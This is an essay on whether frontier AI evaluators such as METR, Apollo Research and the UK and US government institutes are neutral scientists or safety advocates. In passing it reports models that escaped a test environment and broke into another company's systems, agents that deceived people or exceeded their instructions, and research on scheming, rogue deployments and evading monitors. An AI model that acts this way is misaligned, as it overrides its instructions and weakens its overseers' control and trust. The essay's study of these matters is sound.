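# How frontier AI evaluators describe their own role: neutral scientists or safety advocates

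## Who tests frontier AI models, and what could neutrality mean for them?

Frontier AI evaluators are organisations that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities and behaviour. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives the people who supervise it. AI companies run many such tests themselves, while third-party evaluators test a company's models from outside the company. Third-party evaluators have good reason to present themselves as neutral, because their findings can count for or against a product or a proposed law. Yet several of the best-known evaluators have close ties to a community that gives priority to the risk of an AI catastrophe. People disagree over whether to regard them as scientists or advocates, partly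 because "neutral" can mean several things.

### How outside testing works

In most outside tests, the company gives the evaluator remote access to a version of the model, often before release, and the evaluator sets it tasks and records what it does. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an evaluator working this way learns little about the company's internal safeguards. An embedded evaluator instead has continuing, employee-like access inside the company. There have been two short trials. In March 2026 a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a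 test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

Companies say they want outsiders partly as a check on their own judgement. OpenAI describes external assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI companies' industry body, says they bring independent methods and specialised expertise, but insists that they complement a company's internal safety work rather than replace it. There is also a commercial reason. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that wide adoption of AI depends on trust, including the trust of people who doubt the companies.

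Without outside testers, governments would have to take the companies' word. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper of the UK government's testing body, argued that governments needed their own technical expertise because the field was moving so fast. Legislators have begun to add to the demand for outside evaluation. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, California passed a scheme for designating verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, though it doesn't require companies to hire one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and concludes that outside evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

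The main evaluators are these:

- METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in 2026.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, aims to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.
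- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with companies. NIST also has a page for it under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, builds public tools for understanding AI systems. It presented the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations.

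### The AI safety camp

The AI safety camp is the loose community of researchers, funders and campaigners who prioritize catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Much of its money and many of its staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Longtermism is the related view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority now.

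The fullest academic account of the AI safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that several overlapping groups, which formed from the early 2000s around effective altruism, longtermism and the study of threats to human existence, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace it through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, technical research, and prize competitions. A student might read the forums, take the career advice, join an AI company and then write the research that the forums discuss. On their account, the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge are fused, so judging the claims requires understanding the convictions. They distinguish this community from the "AI ethics" community,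 whose members stress harms that AI systems already cause.

People usually count evaluators as part of the AI safety camp, partly because of what they study. The camp worried about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, long before anyone could test for it, and both METR and Apollo Research organise their work around that worry or a closely related one. There are also social ties, as when Apollo Research announced its launch and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main website. Critics also group evaluators with the movement. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness that is hostile to the movement, lists evaluation researchers among the movement's members and cites overlapping funding networks as part of what holds it together.

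But the camp has no formal membership. Ahmed and colleagues define it by values and methods, which people share to varying degrees, and find its members across companies, universities and policy organisations. An engineer may build tests for a safety group because the technical problem is interesting, and a civil servant may use the camp's methods without having a view on longtermism. A forum post, a grant or a former employer is therefore evidence of someone's tie to the camp, but weak evidence of what they believe.

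The labels "AI safety" and "ethics" are themselves disputed. Some people use "AI safety" for preventing any harm from AI, while others reserve it for preventing catastrophes, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the Catastrophic Conception. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects that the narrow usage implies that a biased policing system is not a safety issue for the people it harms. It also objects to "ethics" as the opposing label, because longtermism and effective altruism are themselves positions in moral philosophy. An evaluator can therefore truthfully say that it works on AI safety in the broad sense without saying whether it belongs to the AI safety camp.

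### Four claims in one word

When an evaluator calls itself neutral, or a critic disputes this, they may be talking about its results, its politics, its relations with AI companies or its intellectual allegiance. An organisation can be neutral in one of these respects but not in another.

For results, neutrality means that the evaluator does not distort them to fit a view. Whether a model completed a task is a fact that another tester with the same access could check. Deciding beforehand which dangers to test for and how much evidence of safety is enough, however, takes a good deal of judgement. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers should scrutinise every claim of safety as though it were false, because some failures would be irreversible. Following this rule does not distort the results, but it reflects the view that wrongly calling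 a model safe is worse than holding back a useful one. Someone more worried about the second mistake would require less evidence of safety.

Independent checking is the usual safeguard against bias in results, but there seems to be little of it. Navaie examined ten papers in alignment research, the study of how to keep AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values. Three dealt with safety evaluation or red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. None of the ten cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack that tested its central claim. This was a pilot sample coded by one person, and it is too small to establish a rate for the field, let alone for evaluators' reports, but it gives no reason to assume that results are independently checked.

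An organisation is neutral about policy if it tests models and leaves decisions about laws, audits or pauses to others. Apollo Research does not claim this kind of neutrality. It describes policy recommendations as part of its work, and its chief executive has testified to the US Senate and proposed four steps for the government to take. Apollo could still report its test results accurately, which would make it neutral about results but not about policy. Government testers face a similar difficulty, since they may belong to no movement and still serve a government that has a position on policy. In May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

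METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts none from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Donations don't remove evaluators' dependence on the companies for that access. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who conducts the tests and what becomes public. Researchers who probe models without an invitation may lose access or face legal threats, according to the literature reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Invited evaluators also face limits. Charnock and colleagues report that during the investigation at OpenAI, the visiting team could not query the model involved in the incident.

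That leaves the claim to belong to no camp, which critics of evaluators contested more forcefully in September 2026. Two cases show that this is different from being independent of AI companies. Few people would place the consulting firm Accenture in the AI safety camp, but it has partnered with Anthropic, an AI company, to set up an evaluation practice. METR is in roughly the opposite position, since it takes no money from AI companies but has a mission statement based on the possibility that humanity loses control of AI. Kalkar and colleagues warn about both dangers, which they call industry capture and ideological capture. (They may have a stake in the matter, since their affiliations include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and they want evaluation to cover much more than catastrophic risk.) Lawmakers have addressed industry capture more concretely. A bill in Ohio would require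 licensed verifiers to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, whereas Kalkar and colleagues leave political and ideological conflicts for further research.

Evaluators who worry about AI can still report results that don't support their concerns, just as a cancer researcher who wants fewer people to die of cancer can report that a drug failed. But nobody disputes that cancer kills, while the danger of advanced AI is disputed, and evaluators' findings are among the main evidence. If an evaluator's founders, donors and colleagues already believe the danger is grave, its reason for existing depends on what it is measuring. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it does make a finding of "no danger here" harder for it to publish, and more informative when it does.

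### Advocates, brokers and the edge of science

The political scientist Roger Pielke describes four idealised roles for experts in his book *The Honest Broker*, whose closing argument appears in Pielke (2007), *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. The pure scientist does research and has no wish to engage with policy. The science arbiter answers factual questions that a decision-maker asks. The issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to a single one. The honest broker of policy alternatives clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to others.

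Suppose a legislature is worried that AI models can help people attack power grids. A science arbiter would test the models and report how far they got. An issue advocate would urge the legislature to license them. An honest broker would present several options, including licensing, compulsory audits, liability rules and doing nothing, and explain the likely consequences of each. One document can mix these roles. Charnock and colleagues act as brokers when they list four ways to handle the findings of an embedded assessment, from publishing nothing to publishing a detailed report. They then openly advocate one of these, recommending detailed reports at least every quarter.

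Pielke calls open advocacy a noble role in a democracy, but he warns against "stealth issue advocacy," in which experts present themselves as pure scientists or science arbiters while using their scientific authority to promote a cause. He thinks this is the quickest way to turn science into one more partisan weapon. He made this charge against the United Nations' climate panel, according to a review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Among evaluators, the warning applies to a group that says it only measures but selects and frames its tests to bring about a pause in AI development, not to a group that openly asks for the pause. Stealth advocacy is hard to identify in practice because it depends on intention, which outsiders can seldom observe.

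In a later series of posts, Pielke adds that the roles are ideal types, and he doubts that the pure scientist lasts long in practice. He also thinks committees are best suited to arbitration and brokering, because any single expert has biases and blind spots. A private evaluator that recruits people to one mission differs from such a committee, however careful its staff are.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists describe their role, whereas Pielke tells experts how they ought to choose one. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) introduced the term boundary work for the ways people distinguish science from other activities to gain or protect authority. His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall stressed that science dealt in observable and useful facts when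 he argued against the clergy, but that it was abstract and pure when he argued against engineers, who could point to steam engines and telegraphs. Both descriptions had some truth in them, and he chose the one that suited the rival he faced.

Gieryn identified three occasions that tend to produce boundary work. A profession may want to expand into territory that others claim, to shut out rivals by calling them amateurs or pseudoscientists, or to protect its autonomy by making others responsible for how its knowledge is used. To examine the third, he used a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, written when officials feared that open research was helping the Soviet military. The Academy separated basic research from its applications when arguing against controls on scientists, but made the distinction less clear when reminding legislators that basic research produces useful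 technology.

Evaluators, much like the academy, separate the production of evidence from its use. METR says it publishes research so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, and the AI Security Institute speaks of equipping governments with understanding. By describing themselves this way, evaluators claim scientific authority and leave the decisions, and the blame for them, to others. The description may also be accurate. Gieryn insisted that boundary work need not involve bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied, and the same applies to an organisation that both measures AI systems and hopes to prevent a disaster. His theory is also limited as a tool for criticism, because critics can use it to find an interest behind almost any self-description, sincere or not.

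A mission statement is evidence of how an organisation wants to be seen, and only its conduct can show whether the description is accurate. Neutrality about results can be judged by whether an evaluator publishes findings that disappoint its own supporters and lets others repeat its tests. Testimony, endorsements and draft laws are evidence of its neutrality on policy. Contracts are evidence of its independence, especially the clauses on who may withhold a report, and hiring and grants give some indication of allegiance. Financial records could confirm or refute METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies. Its statement that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority is much harder to check, and the best evidence is in its reports.

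## What do METR and Apollo Research say they are?

METR and Apollo Research have both changed how they describe themselves several times since 2023. METR describes the danger much as it did then, but has become more careful about the role it claims. Apollo still organises its work around scheming, but has changed its legal form, its priorities and some of its vocabulary.

### METR, from ARC Evals to 2026

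METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. METR's *Research* page still lists a 17 March 2023 update on the project's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

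METR stated its neutrality on policy most plainly on its home page in February 2024. It wrote that it aimed to assess risks accurately "rather than advocate for 'faster' or 'slower' AI progress," so that people could use AI when it was clearly safe. "Clearly safe" is a demanding standard, so even this statement took a position on how much evidence of safety is enough. METR also wrote that if an AI system brought a significant risk of global catastrophe, the company that made it should not be the only one deciding whether to build or release it. That is a view about who should govern AI, though not about how fast AI should progress.

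METR said it was "very plausible" that AI systems would end up with goals at odds with a thriving civilisation. It saw no obvious limit to the damage such systems could do if they could also copy themselves and resist being shut down. The two advisers it named were both prominent in the AI safety camp. Paul Christiano ran ARC, and Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

METR's main test at the time was for autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to survive on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and make more copies of itself. Staff gave a model tools for running code and controlling a browser, set it a task such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and repeatedly asked it for its next action. They carried out the actions that were safe and legal and simulated the others. If the model tried to email a stranger, METR diverted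 the message to one of its researchers, who replied in the stranger's place. METR thought misaligned AI was very plausible and a resulting global catastrophe plausible, but it reported on its home page that even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards replication. It added that its tests were not yet robust, partly because it had not fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to remove some of their weaknesses.

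METR also said it might one day certify companies that followed voluntary safety standards, which METR itself would propose. Some people understandably took it for an auditor, and in spring 2024 METR corrected them in a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers. Bloom's wiki entry, *METR (org)*, lists the post under the name of METR's founder, Beth Barnes.

METR wrote that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, so METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. There was no formal agreement that its findings would inform release decisions. Its access was also inadequate. OpenAI had not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 or test the version it eventually released, which had improved on some of the weaknesses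 that limited earlier versions.

METR said in the post that its top priority was "to develop the science of evaluations", and that it didn't need to be an auditor to succeed at this. Governments, company teams or other outside groups could run the tests it designed. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since it places METR within science and leaves oversight to others, along with the blame if either model later caused harm. But METR also chose to tell people that it had provided no meaningful oversight, even though its reputation would have gained from a widespread belief that it had audited the world's best-known AI model.

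METR left open the possibility of doing more, depending on whether governments required companies to give access, whether companies were willing, and whether it could hire enough people without neglecting research. It has since moved much closer to the work it disclaimed. Its list of updates for 2026 includes "independent, predeployment" evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and several external reviews of Anthropic's own reports on the risks of its models. On its About page in November 2026, METR calls such work evaluations, incident investigations and "published assessments", but still doesn't call any of it an audit.

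### A measurement body with an argument

As of November 2026, METR's mission is to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, the risks they bring and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Almost any laboratory could adopt the part about evidence, but the goal of avoiding catastrophic mistakes depends on an argument that METR sets out on the same page.

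METR predicts that AI systems will probably be able, at some point, to do most of what humans can do. Humanity could then lose control of systems that are more capable than people and pursue conflicting goals. METR says most people don't want this, but it could happen unintentionally if decision-makers fail to see the danger, or see it and fail to coordinate. Events might also move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. METR concludes that the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings", ways to verify what developers are doing about risk, and independent institutions that can analyse the evidence. It hopes to be one of those institutions, so its argument is also a case for its own existence.

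Much of this reasoning was already on METR's home page in early 2024, some of it in the same words. METR has since removed finding new cybersecurity exploits from its list of things that AI systems would one day be able to do. A footnote explains that it did so because they can already do this.

On its current About page, METR no longer says, as it did in 2024, that it declines to advocate faster or slower progress, or that a company should not decide alone about a catastrophically risky system. It has also dropped "very plausible" and says only that humanity "could" lose control. The current text thus makes a weaker claim about the danger and no explicit promise to stay out of the argument over pace. Anyone who wants to hold METR to neutrality on the speed of AI development has to cite an old version of its website. However, METR may simply have wanted a shorter page, and removing the promise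 does not mean that METR has broken it.

The argument does not undermine the measurements. A reader who thinks loss of control is a fantasy can still use METR's best-known finding, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years. But they would have reason to question METR's choice of subjects. METR studies autonomy, the automation of AI research and the evasion of monitoring because these matter if AI systems might escape control. An organisation worried about discrimination or fraud would measure other things with equal care.

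The argument is more visible on some pages of METR's website than on others. On a version of its home page that features its research from 2025, METR calls itself a "nonprofit research organization which studies AI capabilities" and says that companies and wider society want to understand what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. This introduction doesn't mention catastrophe or loss of control. Someone who read only that page would think of METR as a group that measures AI models, and would have to open the About page to learn why it measures them.

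### Apollo Research's launch

Apollo Research introduced itself on 29 May 2023, according to its *Our blog* page, and was more open about its intentions than METR. In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Apollo called itself "a new AI evals research organization" and said it would act as "an external auditor of AGI labs", the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A year later, METR declined to call itself an auditor.

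Apollo Research's founding team of eight planned to study strategic deception, in which a model seems to share its developers' goals but does not. They planned to use behavioural tests and interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal workings. They compared their "narrow and deep" approach with that of ARC Evals, which was testing a large range of abilities.

Apollo listed four ways it hoped to have an effect: producing research that others could use, auditing companies' models, demonstrating dangerous abilities in controlled settings, and helping governments write rules. The demonstrations are the hardest to reconcile with neutrality. Apollo hoped they would shift the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show their models were safe, as drug makers and aircraft manufacturers do, instead of the "AI safety community" having to show they were dangerous. An experiment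 can serve this purpose and still be sound. But a researcher looking for a persuasive demonstration will choose different conditions from one who wants to know how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and readers can easily confuse the two kinds of result.

Apollo also promised in its launch post that if it built the best tools it could and found them inadequate for auditing dangerous models, it would make this widely known and "argue for the prevention" of such models' development and deployment. Few scientific bodies promise at their founding to campaign if their tools fail. Apollo appears to have acted on part of the promise in September 2026, when its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo's current home page and About page do not include the promise.

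When it advertised jobs on the same forum later in 2023, Apollo Research described itself as a "London-based AI safety organization" whose primary objective was to minimise catastrophic risks from deceptive AI systems. Apollo made reducing the danger its own objective and treated evidence as a means, whereas METR's mission in 2026 is to find and publish evidence so that others can avoid a catastrophe.

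### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo started under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that takes legal and financial responsibility for a project that isn't a legal entity. In its launch post, Apollo said that it might later become a public benefit corporation, but that it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money. It said that trying to maximise profit from audits or software would create "obvious perverse incentives", and it was unsure whether a for-profit company could be fully compatible with reducing catastrophic risk.

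On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a company. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also said that the response to the risks from AI needed to be much larger, which would be easier as a company. Apollo expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it. It would keep its research arm, with some philanthropic support, and set up a separate team to sell "AGI safety products", starting with software that monitors AI agents. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

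Apollo correctly pointed out that it had discussed this possibility in public since 2023. But the reasons in the announcement are mostly about growth and don't resolve the doubts from 2023. Strong demand shows that customers want what Apollo sells, not that selling it reduces extreme risks. On that question, Apollo referred readers to an essay by its chief executive.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues that the incentives are now close enough for some kinds of work. He expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of current ones, so tools that monitor today's agents should largely carry over. He also thinks ordinary problems overlap with extreme ones. A company that wants to stop an agent leaking its secrets needs a well-calibrated monitoring system, which engineers could adapt to catch a scheming agent. He compares AI safety to solar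 power, which depended first on university science and later on mass manufacturing by companies. He expects much safety work to be automated, with computing costs that could reach $10 million to $100 million in 2026 or 2027.

Hobbhahn admits that a company can be "pulled sideways" towards short-term profit, and that his case depends on the claim that solutions will carry over. In the LessWrong version of *The case for AGI safety products*, he adds that if the incentives are not close enough, such products are "an actively bad idea". A commenter there replied that this reasoning treats incentives as fixed, when they change as a company gains staff and cash, and that many successful start-ups end up selling something they never planned to sell. The commenter concluded that building a successful company is very compatible with AGI safety in the long run. But the same facts can also support a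 worry about Apollo's plan. Hobbhahn's examples show that profit and safety can coincide in one product at one time, but a company that grows and changes direction may later find a different product more profitable.

### The mission seats

Apollo uses the design of its board to protect against this. It reserved the third and sixth seats as "mission seats" for directors who are independent of the company and its funders, and whose mandate allows them to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so one director in three held this mandate, and the proportion would be the same with six seats. Apollo did not mention a veto, and without one the other directors could outvote the mission directors on a decision such as dropping unprofitable research. Apollo did say it was working on further safeguards.

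The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automating AI research leads to an AI takeover in one of two endings. Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo* page describes him as a former OpenAI researcher and the executive director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He left OpenAI in April 2024 after, in a statement quoted on Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* page, "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" as AGI approached.

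Kokotajlo gave up a job at a leading AI company over this kind of concern, so he is a credible person to stand up to investors. He is much less likely to reassure someone who suspects that Apollo has already made up its mind, because he is known for warning that AI could soon escape human control, and Apollo's experiments produce some of the evidence people use to judge such warnings. In Kalkar and colleagues' terms, the mission seat guards against industry capture but not ideological capture. Apollo never claimed otherwise, because the seat exists to protect a mission, and a director who doubted that mission would be an odd choice.

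### From "safety" to "security"

In the January announcement, Apollo wrote mostly about safety. It described its mission as reducing extreme risks, called its software "AGI safety products", and said it wanted to make frontier AI systems "safer for developers and users". In the second half of 2026, Apollo's About page gave its goal as "to secure frontier AI systems across development, deployment, and governance". Apollo now called its monitoring software "an AI security tool" and described the mission behind its change of legal form as "secure AI development and deployment". The page's history of the organisation uses the word "safety" only in the name of a summit.

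The new vocabulary seems to be mainly a change of tone. Computer security usually means protection against hostile people, but in Apollo's version the adversary is the AI system. In a job advert for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, online in August 2026, Apollo Research says it is mainly concerned with risks that come from the model itself, as opposed to people misusing it. By December 2026 the headline on Apollo's home page was "Reducing the risk of misaligned AI", which is the language of the AI safety camp. The security vocabulary suits the security departments that buy monitoring software and the national security officials whom Apollo advises.

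A more important change came in May 2026, when Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that it had shifted its agenda from evaluating models for scheming to a "Science of Scheming", the study of how the behaviour arises in training and how it will develop as models improve. Apollo had introduced itself as an evaluator, but it now called evaluations "our second priority", on the grounds that tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. Evaluations remained part of its work because it needs to observe many models to separate general patterns from the quirks of one system. Apollo's stated reason for the shift was scientific, and nothing in the update suggests that customers asked for it.

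Apollo also said in the update that it expects aligning future models to be "much harder" than aligning current ones. It is studying whether misalignment gets worse as models train on longer tasks. Scientists often have a hypothesis before they run an experiment, and stating it publicly makes it easier for others to check whether it influenced the result. But a finding that scheming fades as models improve would both contradict Apollo's published expectations and weaken the case for its products.

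### One trial, several descriptions

METR describes the result of its best-known study of programmers differently to different readers. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 real tasks. With AI the developers took 19% longer, although they had expected to take 24% less time. On its home page, METR presents this as a surprising finding about productivity and summarizes it as "AI makes them slower". On its donation page, *Why donate?*, it stresses that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

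METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the same trial to existing donors under the heading "Early warning for AI R&D acceleration". AI slowed people down in the trial, but METR explains that tracking whether AI is speeding up AI research is one of its top priorities, and that the method could detect such a speed-up when it comes. METR gives the same figure of 19% and warns that the result is a snapshot of early 2025 in one setting. The descriptions differ in what METR emphasises, and none misstates the result. But a programmer who read about the study on the home page would not learn that METR had run it partly to prepare for AI systems that improve themselves.

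METR is also less modest with donors. *Progress Report March-June 2026* (METR, 2026) calls METR's first Frontier Risk Report more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risk. METR's donation page calls the same report "a pilot assessment". Both may be true in a field with few such assessments, but the two pages would give a reader different degrees of confidence in the report.

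METR reported balanced findings even in a document meant to please supporters, which suggests it did not want only to alarm them. It told donors that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. Agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment.

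One difference concerns METR's work as well as its tone. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR told donors that it was continuing to help AI companies develop their safety policies, which explain how the companies will assess and manage severe risks. On its About page a year later, METR says that it "previously" prototyped the idea behind these policies, an approach that many developers then adopted. METR may have stopped helping in the meantime, but someone who read only the About page would not learn that it had recently been advising the companies whose risks it assesses.

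### Applicants, forum readers and customers

Both organisations tell job applicants about loss of control, but only Apollo asks them to be motivated to work on it. On its *Careers* page, METR says it wants to advance the science of evaluation and develop methods "to track AI risk from loss of control". The page describes coding tests, interviews and a paid work trial, but does not mention applicants' beliefs. The first quality listed on Apollo's *Careers at Apollo* page is "authentic motivation to work on AI safety, including scheming and loss-of-control risks". Apollo assesses applicants' alignment with its mission in the first call and again in the final interview with its leaders.

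This difference matters because it affects who does the research. Apollo also asks for people who stay open to other explanations and avoid "overfitting to a preferred conclusion", and a person can be both motivated and open-minded. But a team selected for motivation will contain few people inclined to doubt that scheming matters, and colleagues who share a concern are less likely to notice when it has influenced an interpretation. METR may end up with a similar team without asking applicants about their motivation. The mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown hosts a recruitment page, *METR*, on which the channel's presenter, Grant Sanderson, describes the staff as "united by a deep care for AI safety", which they direct into research that is "real, grounded, and useful". That is one visitor's impression, written to attract applicants, but it suggests that people who want to work at METR mostly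 share its worries already.

The two organisations are blunter on web forums than on their own sites. METR's denial that it had audited anything is an example, although its website at the time was consistent with this and mentioned only "informal" procedures. Apollo's label for itself on forums has hardly changed. In a late 2025 hiring post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it introduced itself as "Apollo Research (AI Safety evals)". One of the jobs was to manage its relations with the US intelligence community from Washington, so Apollo was presenting itself to the movement as part of AI safety while building ties with officials focused on national security. It told applicants for its research jobs that it chose its own research agenda and decided what to publish.

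Unlike METR, Apollo sells a product. It compares its monitoring software, Watcher, to two standard corporate security tools, one that manages employees' devices and one that detects attacks on them. Security teams set limits on what coding agents may do, and Watcher blocks actions that exceed those limits or steers the agent back to its task. Apollo says on its home page that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) every month for start-ups and multinational companies. The page also lists Apollo's partners and quotes praise from two senior figures at OpenAI, whose models Apollo tests.

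Customers can buy Watcher without believing that AI could escape human control or having heard of scheming. But Apollo Research tells applicants for the team behind Watcher that they would be joining an "AGI safety monitoring team", according to a job board's copy of its *Applied Researcher Monitoring* advert. Selling to such customers is compatible with that purpose as long as Hobbhahn is right that a tool which stops agents leaking passwords also helps to catch agents that scheme. If customers come to want features that have no bearing on scheming, Apollo will have to choose between building those features and pursuing the purpose it describes to recruits.

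## How do the British and American government testers describe themselves?

The British and American government testers present themselves as scientific bodies that inform decision-makers. Politicians renamed both in 2025 and removed the word "safety" from their names, whereas Apollo Research decided for itself when to talk about safety and when to talk about security. Neither institute claims to be independent of the government it serves, so its neutrality on policy depends largely on what that government asks it to do.

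### Britain's institute, from taskforce to "Security"

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had argued in the *Financial Times* that month for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". In November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair.

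In the institute's founding paper, the UK government gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The technology secretary wrote in the foreword that the institute would move discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical" and towards the scientific and empirical. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, because it separated the institute from years of argument on web forums about AI catastrophe, even though the institute was taking over some of the same questions. One of its four testing priorities was loss of control, including whether models could deceive their operators or copy themselves. The others were misuse by criminals and weapon makers, harms to society such as discrimination and damage to democracy, and weaknesses in the safeguards companies build into their systems.

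The government also restricted the role. The institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. In Pielke's terms, the government wanted a science arbiter. It explained that tests might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards worked. That is a good scientific reason for the restrictions, which also protect the institute from blame if a model it has tested later causes harm.

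But in the founding paper the government was not neutral about AI itself, since it hoped that making advanced AI safer would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain. It promised tests "independent of commercial pressures", while acknowledging that these would depend on access that companies had agreed to give. In 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote on its About page that companies gave it "privileged access" to their development methods, and that it supported their safety decisions. The institute therefore works with the companies it examines, although taxpayers fund its budget of £66 million a year.

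The technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. According to the trade news site UKAuthority, his department said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle said the changes would help "unleash AI and grow the economy".

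Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. At the same time, the government said the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. These statements are hard to reconcile because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for.

The timing of the renaming made people suspicious because it came a few days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. UKAuthority noted that the renaming followed controversy over signs that the government was reducing its focus on safety.

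The institute's current name does not match the government's earlier vocabulary. The 2023 founding paper defined "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers. By those definitions, a security institute would have a much narrower job than this one has. The research areas on its 2026 About page include alignment, the control of systems that may be "somewhat misaligned", and whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. These are safety subjects by the 2023 definition and the main concerns of the AI safety camp. The page also lists human influence and the resilience of society but not discrimination, so the renaming removed a subject that mattered most to the AI ethics community while keeping loss of control.

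### Where the institute sits in government

The AI Security Institute now says on its GOV.UK page that it is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the government's work. On an About page from the first half of 2026, it placed itself in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, the government announced that it was splitting up the science department and moving the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office.

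The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but it also put the testers in the department responsible for spreading AI through the civil service. Next to them is a new AI Taskforce whose job is to drive AI strategy and pursue opportunities for growth. Before the move, the science department was already responsible for both testing AI and finding public-sector uses for it. When the government turned the original taskforce into the institute, it left the second job with the department's policy officials.

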